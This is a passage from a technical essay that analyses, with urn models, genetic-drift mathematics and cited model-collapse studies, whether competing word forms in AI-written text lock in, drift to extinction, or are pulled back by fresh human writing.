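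The assumption of an exact fit is also least secure for rare forms. An error in the model's probabilities that would be too small to notice for a common form could make a form with a share of five in a billion vanish from the model's output or become many times too common. Marchi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to expect small errors for every output when there are very many possible outputs. They suggest grouping outputs into broader categories, but then a rare form can no longer be tracked separately. So the plain urn is most reliable for forms whose shares it predicts will hardly change.

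### When one model writes the whole batch

The main objection is that the draws are not independent, because every document in a batch is generated with the same set of parameters from a single training run. If chance events in training leave the model with a 33 per cent probability of using "email" when the word's share of the pool is 30 per cent, that excess affects the whole batch.

In the extreme case, the model draws once per batch and uses the same form throughout, choosing the form in question with probability x. A larger batch then no longer reduces the variance, and the factor 1 − d²/N becomes 1 − d². If every batch is as large as the seed and the form starts at 30 per cent, its final share follows a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution, by the Beta(a/m, b/m) rule for draws that add m balls at a time. The standard deviation is 0.32, however large the seed.

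This distribution is densest at its two ends. In about 35 per cent of reruns the form finishes with less than 5 per cent of the pool, and in about 5 per cent it finishes with more than 95 per cent.

Real batches lie between independent draws and a single draw. The correlation ρ between two documents from the same batch is 0 if their choices of form are independent and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the form's share of the batch is x(1 − x)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. When N is large, the second term in the brackets is negligible, and the share varies about as much as it would across 1/ρ independent draws, however many documents the batch contains. The table shows the results for a form that starts at 30 per cent of a million-document seed, with a million documents in each later batch.

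| Correlation within a batch | Equivalent number of independent draws | Standard deviation of the eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 percentage points |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 3.7 percentage points |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 11.5 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | 32 percentage points |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice between any two documents, yet it makes the spread a hundred times wider. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a large seed protects common forms from chance, but not the urn model itself. The urn now grows by large steps instead of tiny ones, which makes lock-in more important.

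These figures assume that each new model has new biases, which raise a form's share as often as they lower it. If successive models are all biased in the same direction, the share has a trend, and the process is no longer a martingale.

One argument for the plain urn is that many models write the web's new text. If ten models each write a tenth of a batch and their quirks are unrelated, the batch counts as at least ten draws, even if each model always repeats itself. But models that learn from the same pages, or from each other's output, are likely to share quirks, so ten of them may count as only two or three draws. The row of the table that applies depends on how similar different models' outputs are, which researchers can measure.

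### When chance leads to fixation

With equal batches, even a series of single draws leaves both forms in use. The outcome changes if the batches grow quickly enough. Pemantle studied an urn in which the number of balls added at each draw follows a fixed schedule. The relative addition at each draw is the number of new balls divided by the number already in the urn. He proved that the share of one color is certain to end at 0 or 1 exactly when the sum of the squared relative additions is infinite.

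The reason is the factor 1 − d². The average of x(1 − x) falls to zero if the sum of the d² values is infinite and stays above zero if it is finite. The sum of the squared relative additions is infinite in the same cases. When every batch is the size of the seed, the relative additions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares again add up to π²/6, which is finite, so the limit is mixed.

If each batch instead doubles the pool, every relative addition is 1 and the sum is infinite, so one form takes over in every rerun. Because the expected share cannot change, a form that starts at 30 per cent wins in 30 per cent of reruns. Each doubling removes a quarter of the remaining mixture on average, so about 6 per cent of the original mixture is left after ten doublings.

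Under some schedules between these two, fixation occurs in some reruns but not in others. This happens when the batches grow in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the squares of each batch's share of the corpus then have a finite sum.

Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Pólya Urn*, distinguished two outcomes that can both be called "fixation". Under domination, one colour's share tends to 100 per cent, though balls of the other colour may still arrive occasionally. Under monopoly, every new ball after some point has the same colour. For text, monopoly would mean that after some generation no model uses the losing form again. Even then, the old documents that contain it remain in the pool, and its share falls only because the pool keeps growing.

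Monopoly has a positive probability if the pool grows so fast that the sum of 1 divided by its successive sizes is finite, as it is when each batch doubles the pool. Sidorova also proved that monopoly is certain if batches grow exponentially. Under doubling, a batch in the losing form would raise that form to at least half of the pool. If such batches kept returning, the form's share could not tend to zero, so they must eventually stop. A form that starts at 30 per cent of a doubling pool has a 70 per cent chance of losing, and a 51 per cent chance of never being used in any batch.

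Sidorova's other theorem rules out domination for every growth schedule when the documents in a batch are independent, but a batch that amounts to a single draw produces monopoly under steady exponential growth. The results differ because, in a batch of N documents, the variance of the number that use the form is proportional to N when the documents are independent and to N² when the batch is a single draw.

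Training sets have grown faster than equal batches would allow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. But these totals include human text, and only text that models wrote counts as a batch here.

Partial correlation also leads to fixation if the pool keeps doubling, since a fixed ρ above zero still gives an infinite sum, but fixation may take a very long time. With a correlation of 0.01, each doubling removes only about a quarter of one per cent of the remaining mixture. The pool would have to double about 277 times to lose half of it, and no corpus can grow that much. Over ten doublings, the share of a form that starts at 30 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Chance would noticeably affect the form's final share, but the form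 would almost certainly still be in use.

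## The case for gradual extinction when old text is replaced

When a corpus keeps everything, a wording whose share falls by chance still appears in all its old documents, but those documents can disappear when new text replaces old. On this account, the shares of competing wordings drift from one generation to the next until only one wording remains.

The mathematics comes from population genetics. In the Wright-Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher introduced around 1930, a population has a constant size, and each new member copies the gene of a random parent in the previous generation. Suppose 300 plants out of 1,000 carry a gene variant for white flowers. About 300 of the next 1,000 will carry it, but chance might make that 285 or 320, and the new number sets the odds for the following generation. Biologists call this random change genetic drift. Even though neither variant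 is better, eventually either every plant carries the white variant or none does.

In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) describe a chain of learners, each of which learns from samples that the previous one produced. They compare this process to flipping a biased coin many times, making a new coin whose bias matches the results, and then flipping the new coin.

### Words as gene variants

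Linguistic forms can drift in the same way. *Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010), whose title refers to variants of a gene, showed that the frequencies of competing words follow the Wright-Fisher model when people learn those frequencies from each other by Bayesian inference, which combines evidence with prior expectations. Without assuming that any word is better than its rivals, the paper's model reproduces the S-shaped curve along which a new word typically replaces an old one and the tendency of rare words to die out sooner.

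Riis applies the model to text that machines write. The corpus is the gene pool, and each retraining on a finite sample produces a new generation. Suppose a word has a share x of the corpus, and in each generation M newly generated tokens replace a fraction α of the text. If K of the new tokens are the word in question, its share becomes

(1 − α)x + αK/M.

The model draws each token independently at the current frequencies, so K averages Mx and the expected share stays at x. The variance of the new share is α²x(1 − x)/M, where α is the fraction of the text that is new. This is the same formula as for a batch in an accumulating corpus. When α is 1, the process is exactly the Wright-Fisher model.

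A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M tokens with probability (1 − p)^M. For a one-in-a-million word and a million tokens, that is about 37 per cent. If the batch replaces the whole corpus, the word is then lost permanently, provided the next model gives no probability to words it has never seen. Under partial replacement, the word may survive in the retained text. If a quarter of the corpus is replaced at random, a word that occurs only once has about a 19 per cent chance of vanishing in a single generation.

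### Why a closed loop ends with one form

The expected share is also constant in a Pólya urn, so a constant expected share does not by itself imply extinction. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that a loop with no outside data does end on a single random outcome. The argument goes as follows for two competing forms and batches of 1,000 documents.

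The share is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it converges with probability 1. It is also always a multiple of 1/1,000, so to converge it must eventually stop changing. While both forms are in use, the next batch may always contain a different number of each, so the share can stop permanently only at 0 or 1. Borkar's proof covers far more general cases, including continuous quantities, and shows that with a fixed sample size the process stops changing after a finite, random number of generations.

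A form's chance of taking over equals its starting share, as it does in a corpus that keeps doubling. Riis shows that this holds when developers replace any fraction of the corpus above zero. If they replace less text, one form still takes over, but more slowly.

In the urn, by contrast, the steps shrink fast enough to preserve some of the mixture, whereas under replacement new text makes up the same fraction α of the corpus in every generation, so its influence never fades. Models may write all the new text in both cases. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the broader point that the proportion of synthetic data does not alone determine where repeated training leads, because the rule for updating the data also matters. Batches that grow fast enough can also preserve a mixture under replacement,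 so Borkar's finite-time result depends on the fixed sample size.

What counts as a single outcome depends on what the model copies. If it copies whole documents, the corpus ends up as a thousand copies of one document. A model that learns sequences can instead settle on a fixed pattern that keeps more than one symbol. In Crutchfield and Whalen's example, a source strictly alternates between two symbols. A learner that tracks their order reproduces the alternation exactly, so the process stops changing with each symbol still making up half of the text. Similarly, a corpus in which every article writes "email" in the headline and "e-mail" in the body could be stable, with both spellings surviving and no writer departing from the pattern.

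Features that vary by degree, such as sentence length, can lose variety and also show something like lock-in. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) examines a model that repeatedly fits a bell curve to its data and generates new values from the curve. The spread of the values shrinks to zero, while their average settles at a number that differs between runs.

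### How fast rare forms disappear

Suresh and colleagues also worked out how long a word lasts under full replacement. If a word occurs c times in the original corpus, the probability that it is missing k generations later is at most exp(−c·g), where g depends only on k and lies between 1/k and 3/k. For rare words the bound is nearly exact. The value of g is 1 after one generation, about 0.17 after ten and about 0.02 after a hundred. The figures in the table are calculated from these values.

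| Occurrences in the original corpus | Missing after 1 generation | Missing after 10 generations | Missing after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 per cent | 84 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 10 | 0.005 per cent | 18 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 100 | practically never | less than one in 10 million | 14 per cent |
| 1,000 | practically never | practically never | less than one in 100 million |

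If each batch is as large as the original corpus, a rare word's chance of vanishing depends almost entirely on how many times it occurs, not on the size of the corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, a word that appears in only five has about a 42 per cent chance of vanishing within ten generations of full replacement. In a Pólya urn, the word might lose much of its share, but the original five documents would remain.

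Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a similar formula in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* by treating each form's share as a continuous random motion. In their version, a form that starts with c occurrences has probability exp(−2c/k) of being extinct by generation k. A form that starts with a few dozen occurrences therefore has an even chance of lasting about three times that many generations.

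The formula for when the first symbol disappears was tested on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences drawn from 30 symbols and then trained repeatedly on its own output, with 100,000 samples per generation. Over 100 runs, the first symbol disappeared after 310 generations on average, and the distribution of times closely matched the prediction, which had no adjustable parameters. The result supports the drift account for a learner that copies frequencies well, but a language model's vocabulary is far larger than 30 symbols.

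Two experiments used real text. Suresh and colleagues trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and generated a million tokens per generation. The number of distinct words that survived stayed close to their proven bounds, even for models with longer contexts than the proof covers. Riis ran a similar loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of full replacement, between 41 and 47 per cent of the distinct words survived, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the distinct three-word sequences did.

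Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, whereas Riis emphasises how much disappears. These conclusions are compatible because most distinct words in a long text are rare, while common words make up most of its length. A corpus can therefore lose half its vocabulary and still look much the same on a typical page.

Riis's results for partial replacement are harder to interpret. When a quarter of the text was replaced in each generation, 83 to 86 per cent of the vocabulary survived. When half was replaced, the figure was only slightly lower, at 81 to 84 per cent. Yet by Riis's formula, randomly replacing half the text should, in the first generation alone, remove about 30 per cent of the words that occur once, and such words make up a large part of any vocabulary. The experiment seems to have protected the retained text more than the theorem assumes. Perhaps the program kept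 the same passages in every generation, which would have made them a permanent seed.

A lost three-word sequence can reappear. When Riis's model has no record of what follows a pair of words, it predicts the next word from the second word alone. This may regenerate the lost sequence, but it usually produces a more common one, so generic phrasing replaces distinctive phrasing before the words themselves disappear.

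Drift can also remove forms that few people would miss. In another test, Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text, and the loop gradually replaced them with the standard spellings. It also removed rare legitimate words, because the process does not distinguish errors from unusual words.

### How long common forms last

For a common form, the useful measure is how quickly the mixture x(1 − x) declines. If each batch contains N independent documents, the mixture is multiplied by 1 − α²/N on average in each generation. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that simulated loops under full replacement match this rate of decay to within half a per cent.

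With 1,000 documents per batch and full replacement, each generation removes a thousandth of the remaining mixture, so half is gone after about 693 generations. A form that starts at 30 per cent takes about 1,200 generations on average to take over or disappear, according to formulas the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta developed in the 1960s.

If 1,000 new documents replace only a quarter of a 4,000-document corpus each generation, α² is 1/16 and the mixture takes about 11,000 generations to fall by half. This assumes that the retained three quarters contain the form in exactly the same proportion as before. Deleting documents at random adds noise, which Riis includes in a fuller version of the theorem, and the time falls to about 6,300 generations. If developers always delete the oldest quarter, it falls to about 4,300, because no document stays in the corpus for more than four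 generations.

The next table compares these processes with the urn. In each case the seed has 4,000 documents, exactly 30 per cent of which use the form, and models write 1,000 independent documents per generation. The figures are standard deviations, in percentage points, of the form's share across reruns. Those for partial replacement are based on the assumption that deletion doesn't change the form's share.

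| Generation | All old text replaced | A quarter of the corpus replaced | All old text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Eventually | 46 | 46 | 0.7 |

In the long run, every rerun under replacement ends at 0 or 100 per cent, while the urn's shares stay close to where they started. But if developers train a new generation of models about once a year, the next decade will cover only about ten generations. Over that period, replacing a quarter of the corpus produces a spread of 1.1 points across reruns and keeping everything produces 0.6, a difference nobody could detect from the history of one web.

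Within ten generations, drift can eliminate forms that occur only a few times, but it barely changes the frequency of common ones. With a million independent documents per batch instead of 1,000, even full replacement would move a form at 30 per cent by only about 0.14 percentage points.

This reassurance about common forms depends on the documents being independent. If one model writes an entire large batch and its documents have a correlation of 0.01, half the mixture disappears after about 69 generations of full replacement. After ten generations, the share of a form that began at 30 per cent has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, half the mixture disappears in about seven generations. The shares of common forms could then change a great deal within the period that matters.

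### When models do not copy exactly

All these rates assume that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, apart from sampling error. Gilestro tested several small neural networks and found departures in both directions. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. When trained repeatedly on its own pictures of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations.

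Spreading probability in this way acts like mutation, because it can bring back a form that the corpus has lost. Language models also give some probability to every token in their vocabulary, so extinction need not be permanent for them, although it is in Riis's simplest models. A form can still be practically extinct if its probability is so low that it is unlikely to appear in any batch. Spreading can also distort the mix. Gilestro notes that a network may retain every item but in the wrong proportions, so a count of surviving words can miss the distortion.

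Concentration on common outputs speeds up drift and also gives the leading form an advantage. The expected share is then no longer constant, and a form at 30 per cent has less than a 30 per cent chance of replacing all the others. What happened to the image generator is therefore weak evidence of how fast chance alone would remove variety from text.

### Freezing without randomness

Sampling error vanishes as the corpus grows, so in the limit of infinite size each batch reproduces the current proportions exactly. Riis worked out which mixtures reproduce themselves in this limit for an n-gram model. For a text of only two symbols, A and B, and a model that looks one symbol back, the only condition is that the pairs AB and BA are equally common. Any long text meets this condition, because it must switch back from B to A before it can switch from A to B again.

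The share of B can therefore stay at 30 per cent or any other value. Riis proves that a similar continuum exists for any number of symbols and any context length, and that every such mixture is a blend of endlessly repeating sequences. In the two-symbol case, these sequences are A repeated, B repeated, and A and B in strict alternation.

A share in such a corpus stays at the seed's value in every rerun from the same seed. This is not lock-in, because early chance did not set the share. A plain urn with an enormous seed behaves in almost the same way, so a share that stays level through several generations of models is consistent with either process.

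A frozen share also doesn't return to its earlier value after a disturbance. If a popular style guide moved "email" from 60 to 65 per cent, later models would keep reproducing 65 per cent. Past events can have lasting effects on the mix even when random sampling has none. Riis points out that most of these mixtures are temporary in a finite corpus, because drift eventually breaks them up. But with a billion independent documents in each batch and full replacement, losing half the variety would take about 693 million generations.

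## The case that fresh human text undoes lock-in

The urn and the drift account both assume that models write all the new text. In practice people write much of it, and researchers who study model collapse often recommend mixing human data into training. Some mean keeping the original human corpus, while others mean adding new human text. New human text pulls a share towards its value in human writing as a whole, whereas the original corpus can at best hold it near its value in the seed.

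### Old human text and new human text

If developers keep the seed while models add a batch of equal size each generation, the seed makes up a tenth of a ten-batch pool and a hundredth of a hundred-batch pool. Like the starting balls of any Pólya urn, it limits how much the final share can vary, but nothing pulls the share back once chance has moved it. Dey and Donoho credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues with showing that this kind of accumulation avoids collapse, but it does not prevent lock-in.

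*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar process. Each new model learned word frequencies from ten samples, drawn at random from the human data and the output of all earlier models. Later models' distance from the first soon levelled off, and only one run in a hundred was reduced to a single word within 500 generations. When the samples came only from the latest few models, eventually only one word remained.

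Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, proved that text generated from the seed cannot improve on the seed as evidence of how people write. Any estimate of the human distribution that uses the later text can be averaged over everything the models might have written from that seed. The average depends on the seed alone, and for the usual measures of error it is at least as accurate as the original estimate. The theorem still applies if developers keep the seed and train on it again. New human documents are different because they contain information the seed lacks.

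### How human inflow changes the urn

Let p be the human share, the fraction of independently written human passages that use a form. Each new document comes from a person with probability h, the human inflow, and then uses the form with probability p. Otherwise a model writes it and uses the form with probability x, its current share of the pool. The urn function is therefore

f(x) = hp + (1 − h)x.

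If "email" has 60 per cent of the pool, people now use it 80 per cent of the time and h is 0.1, then the next document uses it with probability 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62. Setting f(x) equal to x gives h(p − x) = 0, so the only fixed point is p. The theorem of Hill, Lane and Sudderth then implies that the share converges to p in every rerun for any constant h above zero, so even a small steady inflow of human text prevents lock-in in the strict sense.

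Probability theorists call this process a step-reinforced random walk. At each step, the walker either repeats a randomly chosen earlier step or takes a new, independent one. Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks*, trace the rule to Herbert Simon, who used it to explain why power laws appear in many kinds of data. They proved that the average of all the steps converges to the mean of the distribution that new steps are drawn from, as long as the probability of repeating a step is below 1.

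Convergence can be extremely slow. In a pool of g equal batches, the newest batch makes up 1/g of the text, and people wrote a fraction h of that batch. Each new batch therefore multiplies the expected gap between x and p by 1 − h/g, and the product of these factors is roughly g^(−h). Franchini gives the same exponent for any urn function that is a straight line with a slope below 1.

By this rule, about 32 per cent of the gap remains after ten generations if h is 0.5, and about 79 per cent if h is 0.1. The exact products for a pool of ten equal batches are slightly higher, at 35 and 82 per cent. The rule is most accurate when text arrives in small amounts, as the next table assumes.

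| Human inflow | Gap left when the pool has grown tenfold | Gap left when it has grown a hundredfold | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89 per cent | 79 per cent | about a millionfold |
| 0.1 | 79 per cent | 63 per cent | about a thousandfold |
| 0.25 | 56 per cent | 32 per cent | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 32 per cent | 10 per cent | fourfold |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | twofold |

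In the example with h = 0.1, "email" would climb only from 60 to 64 per cent while the pool grew tenfold. An observer could easily conclude that its share had settled. Even if people wrote all the new text, a tenth of the gap would remain after tenfold growth, because the old documents would still be in the pool.

Estimates of the AI-written share of new websites and new articles range from 35 to 50 per cent. That would put h between 0.5 and 0.65 for the web as a whole, if people who write without a model do not pick up wording from models either. For a particular form, however, h refers only to the relevant passages, so it could be much lower for product descriptions than for court judgments.

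Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved a similar result for a much wider class of models. Suppose the distance between a model trained on n purely human samples and the human distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−r). If a fixed fraction h of the text added in each generation is human, the rest comes from the model, and developers keep everything, then the distance after t generations shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−h) and t^(−r), apart from a logarithmic factor when h equals r. For a single share, r is 1/2, so the scarcity of human text limits the guaranteed rate when h is below 1/2, and ordinary sampling error limits it when h is above 1/2. In simulations of 2,000 generations with three simple kinds of generator, the measured rates broadly matched these predictions.

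Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not directly cover cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models minimise in pretraining. They tested the idea on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned 50 times in succession on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own output. The variety of the model's output fell almost to zero without human text, but with 10 per cent human text the model kept most of its variety and continued to improve at predicting unseen Wikipedia text. This is good evidence that a little human text prevents collapse, but they did not track whether the share of any particular form returned to its level in human text.

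The theory also does not specify whose writing determines p. Wang and colleagues show that if the human samples have a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. A crawler that mostly reaches commercial pages would pull shares towards the habits of the people who write them.

Filtering out AI text raises h, and Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula gives the amount. Suppose people write half of the new text, and a detector removes 72 per cent of AI documents and 4.5 per cent of human ones, as Visokay and colleagues' detector did in their checks on English text. People would then have written about 77 per cent of the remaining text, and the pool would need to grow about 2.5-fold, instead of fourfold, to halve a gap. But the detector may be more likely to remove human documents that use wording common in AI text, which would also change p.

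### Why early accidents can still dominate

The average gap shrinks in the same way for every h above zero, though the speed depends on h. The random part of the gap behaves differently when h is above one half than when it is below.

When the pool holds n documents, the chance error from a single document can move the share by about 1/n. By the time the pool has grown to N documents, human inflow has reduced that movement to (n/N)^h of its original size. Its contribution to the variance is therefore proportional to n^(2h−2) divided by N^(2h), and the divisor is the same for every n. If h is below 1/2, the terms n^(2h−2) have a finite sum, so the first few make up a substantial part of the total however large the pool becomes. If h is 1/2 or more, the sum grows without limit, and any fixed set of early terms becomes a negligible part of it.

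Hu and Zhang report the exact version of this result, which Jean Bertoin proved. When h is below 1/2, the deviation from p approaches a random number multiplied by n^(−h), and early events largely determine that number. Suppose two reruns are 4 and 2 points above the human share once the pool is large. When the first has fallen to 2 points, the second will be at about 1, and neither is likely to fall below p.

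When h is above 1/2, the deviation follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/((2h − 1)n)). At h = 0.75, this is about 1.4 times the standard deviation for a purely human corpus of the same size, and the direction of an early chance deviation no longer matters in the long run.

When h is small, the early period matters almost as much as in the plain urn. With no human inflow, 90 per cent of the remaining uncertainty is resolved by the time the pool has grown tenfold. For the random multiplier, the figure is about 84 per cent at h = 0.1, 68 per cent at h = 0.25 and 37 per cent at h = 0.4, assuming documents arrive one at a time and the share does not move far.

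Majumdar and Maulik (2025), in *Functional limit theorems and phase transition for step reinforced random walks*, found that a similar transition occurs when the walker remembers some past steps better than others. It again depends on whether the accumulated variance of a suitably rescaled martingale stays bounded. This result is relevant to developers who give recent pages more weight.

These deviations are small for common forms in a corpus of many independent documents, but they can be large if a single model writes most of each batch. The table gives the standard deviation across reruns, in percentage points, for a form that starts at its human share of 30 per cent. The figures assume very large batches of equal size and a correlation of 0.1 between model-written documents in the same batch.

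| Human inflow | Pool of 10 batches | Pool of 100 batches | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

With 10 per cent human inflow, the spread after ten batches is only a fifth smaller than with none. The two processes would therefore be hard to tell apart after a decade of yearly retraining, even though their limits are completely different. With 50 per cent human inflow, the spread after ten batches is less than a third of what it is with none.

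### When human inflow fades

These results require h to stay constant. If h declines, the gap closes completely only if the yearly additions of human text, each measured as a fraction of the whole pool at that time, have an infinite sum. With equal batches, the human text added in generation g is h/g of the pool. For constant h, the sum of these fractions grows without limit, like a logarithm, so the share reaches p.

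Now suppose that people write half of the second batch, a third of the third, a quarter of the fourth and so on. Successive batches then multiply the gap by 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on. The infinite product of these factors is exactly 1/2, so half of the original gap never closes. Later human text also does not fully erase the chance errors that models introduce along the way, so reruns settle at different values and lock-in returns.

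This can happen even if people don't write less. If they write the same amount in every generation while the models' output grows in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the pool grows roughly as the square of the number of generations, so the human additions, as fractions of the pool, have a finite sum. A slower decline can be harmless in the long run. If h falls only as 1 divided by the logarithm of g, the sum is still infinite and the share still reaches p, but far too slowly to observe.

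### When new text replaces old

Under replacement, human inflow closes the gap much faster, because no stock of old documents slows the change. If each batch replaces the whole corpus, the expected gap is multiplied by 1 − h in every generation. At h = 0.1, about 35 per cent of the gap remains after ten generations, compared with about 80 per cent under accumulation. At h = 0.5, about 0.1 per cent remains.

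The share does not settle at p, however, because every model learns from a new sample of limited size. Borkar showed that a closed loop ends with one form, and also proved that if any fraction of the samples, however small, comes from outside, the distribution keeps changing at random in the long run, with the outside distribution as its average. Samples from such a loop are noisier than samples taken directly from the outside source, and Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

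For a single share the size of the noise is easy to calculate. Suppose each generation has N documents, and let V be the long-run variance of the share. A fraction (1 − h)² of the previous generation's variance carries over, and sampling N documents adds some more. Setting the variance equal in successive generations gives

V = [p(1 − p)/N] / [1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − h)²].

With N = 1,000, h = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.033, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 purely human documents. The mixed batch is as noisy as a sample of about 190 human documents. An early accident loses half its effect in about seven generations, so there is neither lock-in nor fixation, and knowing that a form stands at 35 per cent today is little help in predicting its share thirty generations from now.

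The fluctuations can still be large. If the 900 model-written documents in each batch have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 25 percentage points. A form could then dominate the corpus for several generations and later almost disappear, even if people's use of it never changed.

If people use a rare form once in 1,000 documents, it is missing from about 37 per cent of purely human batches of 1,000 documents. In the loop with h = 0.1 and independent documents, it is missing from about 67 per cent. Its average frequency is still one in 1,000, because it tends to appear in several documents when it appears at all, and human writers eventually bring it back. But its absence matters to anyone who uses a model trained on a batch without it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from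 one generation to estimate the risk of such losses over a fixed number of generations, when each generation trains on fixed quotas of new real data and the previous model's output.

Bakshi and Chakraborty derived the same formula for an entire vocabulary and worked out what happens as the batches grow. They treat predicting the next word in a fixed context as estimating a list of probabilities, and measure error by the expected squared distance from the human probabilities. Their conditions depend on how much human text each batch contains:

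- If the human fraction stays above some fixed minimum, the error tends to zero for any sequence of batch sizes that grows without limit. With batches of constant size, it never falls below the first model's error.
- If the human fraction declines towards zero, the error still vanishes as long as the fractions have an infinite sum and the reciprocals of the batch sizes have a finite one. A human fraction of 1/t in generation t is enough if the batches grow as t².

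They also give a batch size that guarantees an improvement on the previous model. At a human fraction of 10 per cent, the guarantee requires each batch to be about 5.3 times as large as the last. No developer could sustain that growth for long, but the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the error can fall over many generations without it.

In their simulations, when the human fraction was 1/t and batches grew as t², the error vanished under replacement but apparently not under accumulation. The rule for fading inflow explains the difference. When batches accumulate, the newest is about 3/t of the pool, so its human text is about 3/t² of the pool, and these fractions have a finite sum. Keeping old text protects a corpus from drift but also preserves errors that new human text would otherwise correct.

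### Reusing the same human corpus

Developers can also repeat the original corpus in every training set so that its weight never falls. In the main mixed-data case that Seddik and colleagues studied, each model trains on the same N human samples and n samples from the latest model. This resembles human inflow, except that a word's share returns to its value in the seed corpus. If people use "email" 60 per cent of the time but a small seed happens to contain it 65 per cent of the time, the share will fluctuate around 65 per cent, because the constant weight corrects later random drift but preserves the seed's sampling error.

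Seddik and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the first model then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. Their bound guarantees that this distance is small only if the size of the synthetic sample grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the human one. Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost any use of synthetic text.

The requirement is much stricter than necessary for a single share. If the synthetic documents are independent and n equals N, the share fluctuates around the seed's value, x, with a variance of about x(1 − x)/(3N). As n grows without limit, the variance approaches x(1 − x)/(2N), only half of the seed's original sampling variance. By another theorem in their paper, the expected concentration of the word probabilities also stays close to that of the original distribution even when n is much larger than N,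 provided N is large. The logarithmic condition comes from a worst-case bound over the whole vocabulary, so a developer who exceeds it loses a guarantee but may not lose any accuracy that matters.

### Does a small synthetic fraction spoil the result?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the optimistic theorems. They found that even if only 1 per cent of a training set is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Their theory concerns linear regression. With n examples, d weights to learn, noise of variance σ² and a synthetic fraction s, the test error is approximately

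σ²d/n + s²c²,

where c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. Only reducing s towards zero, or improving the synthetic data, removes it.

A variant's share behaves the same way. If 1 per cent of a corpus comes from a fixed source that uses a form 20 points more often than people do, the form's share will be 0.2 points too high no matter how large the corpus grows. This is a loss of accuracy rather than lock-in, because every rerun with the same source produces the same error. Training also happens only once, so the model's output never affects its source. The result would bear on lock-in if developers reused one old set of synthetic text indefinitely, since that set would preserve whatever accidents had shaped the model that wrote it.

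Dohmatob and colleagues also found that the plateau disappears when each model trains on both real data and the previous model's output. The error from the original synthetic source shrinks by a factor of s² each round, and the remaining error settles at 1/(1 − s²) times the error of training on real data alone. For s = 0.9, that multiple is about 5.3, the same as the ratio of the variances in the replacement example with h = 0.1. The researchers consider the method hard to use in practice because it needs a lot of real data and reliable labels showing which data is real.

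The evidence that small synthetic fractions harm language models is mixed. Dohmatob and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on simple children's stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from more data. They expected a plateau to follow, but did not show one for these mixtures. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports larger experiments with one round of training, where synthetic text did not necessarily make predictions worse. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text sped up learning considerably, but adding textbook-style text written from scratch often did harm. The effect of a mixture therefore depends on the kind of synthetic text as well as the amount.

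Systematic errors matter more when models train on each other's output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines image generators that receive a constant fraction of new real data in every generation. Truncation error alone is enough to make these models drift from the real distribution over successive generations.

In the urn with human inflow, if every model uses a form e percentage points less often than its training data does, the form's share settles where the pull of human text balances the models' bias. That share is p − e(1 − h)/h, where p is the form's share in human text and h is the human fraction of new text. A bias of one point lowers the final share by one point when half of new text is human, and by nine points when a tenth is. The final share is the same in every rerun, whatever happened in the early draws.

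## The case that selection decides which forms win

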